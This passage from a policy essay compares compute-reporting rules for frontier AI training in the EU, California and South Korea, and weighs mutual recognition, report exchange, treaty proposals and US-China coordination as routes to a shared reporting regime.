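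Recognition saves companies work, but the second government may end up knowing less. Exchanging reports gives governments more information but doesn't save companies work. Belfield imagines AI safety institutes telling each other something as simple as the date a named company plans to start training. Governments would have to agree which parts of the reports to share, how soon, and what the recipient may do with them. Two agencies could do this under a memorandum if their laws let them share confidential filings. Exchange suits governments that distrust each other's regulators, because each keeps its own system. But a government can only share what it collects, and the US government currently has no compulsory compute reports to share.

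A treaty with a single threshold would commit every member to require reports on the same training runs. Governments would have to agree on the number, the unit and the procedure for changing both, and the United States would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. A president could sign an executive agreement instead, but the next president could withdraw from it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Even if the treaty were ratified, the threshold alone wouldn't let governments check whether the reports were true.

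Governments don't have to take these steps in order. Recognizing each other's filings is useful between friendly governments, but neither the United States nor China would accept a filing with the other in place of its own. They could skip that step and go straight from a shared form to exchanging short reports.

### Three developers under three laws

Three hypothetical companies, Sorak, Brightwater and Corvid, sell general-purpose models in Europe, California and South Korea. Each has more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, and none has trained a larger model than the one shown. Sorak spends $300 million a year on AI research, while Brightwater and Corvid spend several billion each.

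| | Sorak (Seoul) | Brightwater (San Francisco) | Corvid (Seattle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| EU now | Notify the Commission | Notify the Commission | Notify the Commission |
| California now | Nothing | Nothing | Report incidents and internal-use risks, but no compute figure |
| South Korea now | Nothing | Nothing | Submit risk-management results, if the model meets the other conditions |
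| Common tier above 10^26 | EU notice only | EU notice only | One common report for all three |
| Common tier based on research spending | EU notice only | One common report for all three | One common report for all three |

The current rules give odd results. Sorak must report its model to the EU but not to its own government, and California receives no report of a large model trained in San Francisco.

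Corvid has duties in South Korea because of the 10^26 threshold described in Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). It has no office there, so it probably also needs a local representative. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* lists the draft decree's tests: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $750 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, or a million daily users in Korea. Corvid meets the first through its worldwide revenue. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check such duties before they launch.

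Suppose the three jurisdictions agree on a common upper tier at 10^26 and the EU keeps its lower threshold. Corvid then files one form that all three accept. California gets a compute figure for the first time, and the EU gives up nothing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends a similar structure for the danger levels in companies' safety policies, with a common minimum that any company may exceed.

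But nothing changes for Brightwater, even though it could easily have the best model of the three. Anthropic's disclosure is evidence that this could happen. An upper tier works better if it depends on company size. Under the combined rule's $1 billion spending test, Brightwater would also file the common report, and Sorak would still deal only with Brussels.

Filing in their home country also poses a practical problem for Brightwater and Corvid. Both are American, and no federal office is currently responsible for receiving their reports. Until Congress creates one, California would have to receive them, which is awkward for a company based in Seattle.

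### Legal routes already open

California's SB 53 already contains a small version of recognition. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules on incident reporting that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own. A developer that declares it will follow a designated rule meets California's incident duty by complying with that rule, and breaks California law if it violates the rule. The federal rule doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state could end up less informed.

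The clause covers incidents but not training runs, and it applies only to federal rules, so a notice to the European Commission can't qualify. The legislature could fairly easily extend the clause to foreign reports, but would first have to create a duty to report compute.

Still, this is a safer way to replace state rules than the federal override in the FRONTIER Act. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned in June about overriding state laws before evaluation methods and qualified assessors exist. Doing so could leave a period with no state law and no working replacement. Under SB 53's clause, California's rule stays in force until state officials are satisfied with the federal one.

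The EU has more room to act. Its AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable secrecy arrangement. The Act also allows foreign assessors to be accepted under an agreement with their country, but only for high-risk AI systems, not for notices about large models. The Commission could start exchanging reports under existing law, but full recognition of foreign reports would probably need an amendment. South Korea's government can change its threshold by decree.

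American states can't make treaties, but they can cooperate with foreign governments to some extent. California's carbon market has been linked with Quebec's since 2014, and a federal judge rejected the first Trump administration's challenge to the arrangement in 2020. Sharing a reporting form would be a much smaller step than linking markets.

Foreign governments will also be able to read the California emergency office's yearly reports on critical safety incidents. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The office must leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, so the reports will be better for spotting patterns than for investigating a particular model.

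### Could California or the EU do it alone?

A large market's rules sometimes become the standard elsewhere. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect when the rules come from the EU, and California's limits on car exhaust spread in much the same way. It happens when a company finds it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to make two versions of a product.

Counting compute fits this pattern quite well, because a developer that sells in Europe needs records that satisfy the European Commission, and keeping a second set for another country is extra work. Public documents spread too, because anyone in Beijing can read a safety framework that a company published for California. Confidential reports don't spread this way, because a company that sends one to Brussels has no reason to send a copy to Tokyo and can easily prepare a second version with fewer answers.

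Europe's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models has had mixed results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. No leading Chinese developer signed. Companies can also withhold products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its models that handle images out of Europe. Few would leave a market that size just to avoid filing a notice, but the EU's notice also brings testing and security duties.

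California has a different kind of leverage, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. New York and Illinois have also imitated its law. In the Carnegie report on SB 53, Ziosi and others expect many governments to face the same questions, such as how to get an incident report when a model does serious harm within their borders. But Congress could override California's rules, unlike the EU's.

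Together, California and the EU could probably establish a common method for counting training compute and a common reporting form, but neither has much power over a Chinese laboratory that keeps its best model in China.

### What the existing forums have produced

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, already runs a shared AI reporting framework. It opened in February 2025 and is based on the code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023 through the Hiroshima Process. The first 20 reports appeared in April 2025, and the organisations that filed them ranged from a preparatory school to Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

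The OECD's reporting form is a decent start, because competing companies answered the same questions in public. But companies mainly describe how they manage risk. They don't have to report the training compute of each model, and nobody checks their answers. The OECD could add a confidential page of figures for large developers, but governments would have to make it compulsory. China isn't an OECD member, so it might not accept the organisation as the permanent host of the reporting regime.

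The international network of AI safety institutes has produced testing methods rather than reports. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and South Korea, launched it in November 2024. They have tested models together in several languages and tried out tests for AI agents. This work matters for the capability entries on a reporting form, since two institutes can get different scores from the same model if they set up the test differently. The network would be a good place to send training dates and requests for testers, but China doesn't belong to it either.

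Its members' priorities have also diverged. Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes in 2025. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* interprets such renaming as a change of policy, because "safety" suggests a shared danger and "security" suggests an advantage over others. That may read too much into a name, but an institute that sees itself mainly as a security agency will probably be slower to share what companies tell it.

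China takes part in the United Nations, where the General Assembly has created a new 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. The panel's reports cover only non-military AI and are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Neither body can require a company or a state to disclose anything. Once the regime produces reports on training compute, the panel would be a sensible author for a public summary of them.

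Technical standards bodies are less visible and may be more useful. American and Chinese delegations both work on the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart. In December 2023, this committee's work led to a standard for how organisations manage AI, and companies can now seek certification against it. A standard for counting training compute would be narrower and more technical. But a full standard commonly takes about three years, so one started in January 2027 might arrive in 2030. Governments should therefore adopt something like the Commission's count now and let the committee refine it later.

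### What the treaty proposals would leave behind

Most treaty proposals go well beyond reporting. Two of the more detailed ones differ enormously over where to set the threshold.

| | Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 FLOP, rising over time | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP |
| What happens above it | Notice to the government; later, risk assessments and possibly approval | Approval and monitoring above 10^22; a ban above 10^24 |
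| Pressure to join | Access to advanced chips | Access to chips, sanctions and, if needed, disruption of AI projects |
| Useful for reporting alone | Notices, common standards, a secretariat, a chip register | Adjustable numbers, a small council, chip tracking, whistleblower channels |

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would grow in five stages. AI safety institutes would test new models, then share information, and governments would agree on common standards at summits. The agency would later monitor whether states and companies followed those standards, and might eventually inspect data centres. Most of the early stages would work in a reporting regime. Belfield also suggests a permanent secretariat to keep work going between summits. It would be cheap and useful whatever else governments agree on.

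The accompanying Secure Chips Agreement would stop members from exporting large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that the agency hadn't found compliant. Belfield thinks a basic chip register could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A reporting regime that governments would accept could include the register but not the export ban, which would turn a duty to report into a condition for taking part in AI at all. China might like getting chips in return for reports, but an American government that wants to keep its export controls would not.

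The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims instead to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced the draft, thinks such AI could kill everyone. Under it, all three invented developers would be breaking the law, because their training runs are 20, 80 and 300 times the size of the largest one allowed.

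Such low limits require very close control of chips. The draft would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations but only 18 days to perform 10^22. The chip limit therefore makes the ban fairly hard to evade but leaves the lower threshold easy to evade. A reporting regime for large developers can ignore clusters that small.

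Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and think a real agreement might leave them out of its main text. They would also leave decisions to a council that initially includes only the United States and China, because an agreement is easier to change when fewer parties have to consent. Both ideas would help a reporting regime avoid the problems of the old computer export limits. An earlier version of the proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that governments might prefer smaller steps that don't yet shut down research; reporting is an obvious candidate.

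In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. The companion piece, Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. A reporting regime would keep the reports and audits but drop the constraints. It would also depend less on the argument for mutual restraint, since neither country would have to slow down. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) similarly proposes strict oversight above a compute threshold, with audits of models, information security and company governance. A reporting regime could use these audits to check what companies declare.

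*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the policies in eight proposals, including the draft by Scher and colleagues. Seven include a register of where chips are, six include satellite surveillance, and five include reports on how companies use their compute. Only four require approval before training, and four require switches that can disable chips remotely. At least among people who write treaties, then, the tools that a reporting regime needs have the widest support.

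Koopmanschap and Barten also explain why the threshold matters for verification. They find that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. By the earlier estimate, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29 megawatts, while one of 10^25 needs about 3. Satellites could therefore help verify a treaty threshold of 10^26, but not one of 10^25 unless the hidden run took place at a large site. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic and finds that governments could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. That is reasonable for known data centres, but satellites may still miss an unknown 3-megawatt site.

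### Who should go first

Starting at the United Nations would give every country a say, but it looks like the slowest way to get reports filed. In September 2025, according to China Focus, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China supported multilateral oversight at the same meeting. A UN negotiation would therefore begin with the United States, which would be the main source of reports, opposed to the idea.

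A few willing states could move much sooner. Belfield thought an agency of American allies without China was most likely to come first, because of general hostility, Chinese anger about chip controls and Western fears of espionage. The EU and South Korea already have compute rules, Britain has a strong testing institute, and California could copy their reporting form. Together they could require companies to count compute the same way and test whether exchanging reports works. However, most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the group would depend on foreign companies' cooperation for information about models not sold in their markets.

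The United States and China could fill that gap, and their governments are at least talking. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an AI dialogue that emerged from the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, but Washington had issued no matching statement. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal excluded chip controls and that China hadn't said whether it accepted. In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

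These results are limited, though keeping chips out of the alert proposal was a good idea that a reporting agreement could copy. A more mundane obstacle is that neither country has one office clearly in charge. Asia Society lists at least eight Chinese bodies with a stake in the subject and finds that American agencies are also competing for the lead. Before an American official could send a report to China, someone would have to decide which Chinese body should receive it.

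American distrust of China is another obstacle. NIPP (2026), a paper from the defence think tank the National Institute for Public Policy, criticises recent American strategy documents for paying too little attention to China's "revisionist intentions", meaning its wish to change the international order. People who share that view may expect China to cheat on any agreement it signs. Cheating would do less harm under a reporting regime than under a limit on training, and the United States could stop sending reports if China's looked false.

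China's likely objection is about its rank in AI. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that slows both countries. A reporting agreement doesn't lock any country into its current position, so it shouldn't need such a threat. Making one would probably persuade China that the reports were for enforcing export controls after all.

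Experts from the two countries have begun work on the technical side. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that the other side can check, using oversight, technical proofs or the computing infrastructure itself. It says the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. A claim such as "this company trained two models above 10^25 FLOP last year" would be good to practise on, since a false claim wouldn't put either country in immediate danger.

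The willing states can work in parallel with the United States and China. The EU, Britain, South Korea and California could agree during 2027 on how to count compute and on a reporting form. Meanwhile, the United States and China could set up their alert channel and each name an office to answer it. If those offices later exchanged a yearly list of models, they could use the same form, so the states that draft it should invite Chinese engineers to comment early and leave out any question about where the chips came from. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar order for slowing AI development, starting with domestic rules and widening them into international coordination.
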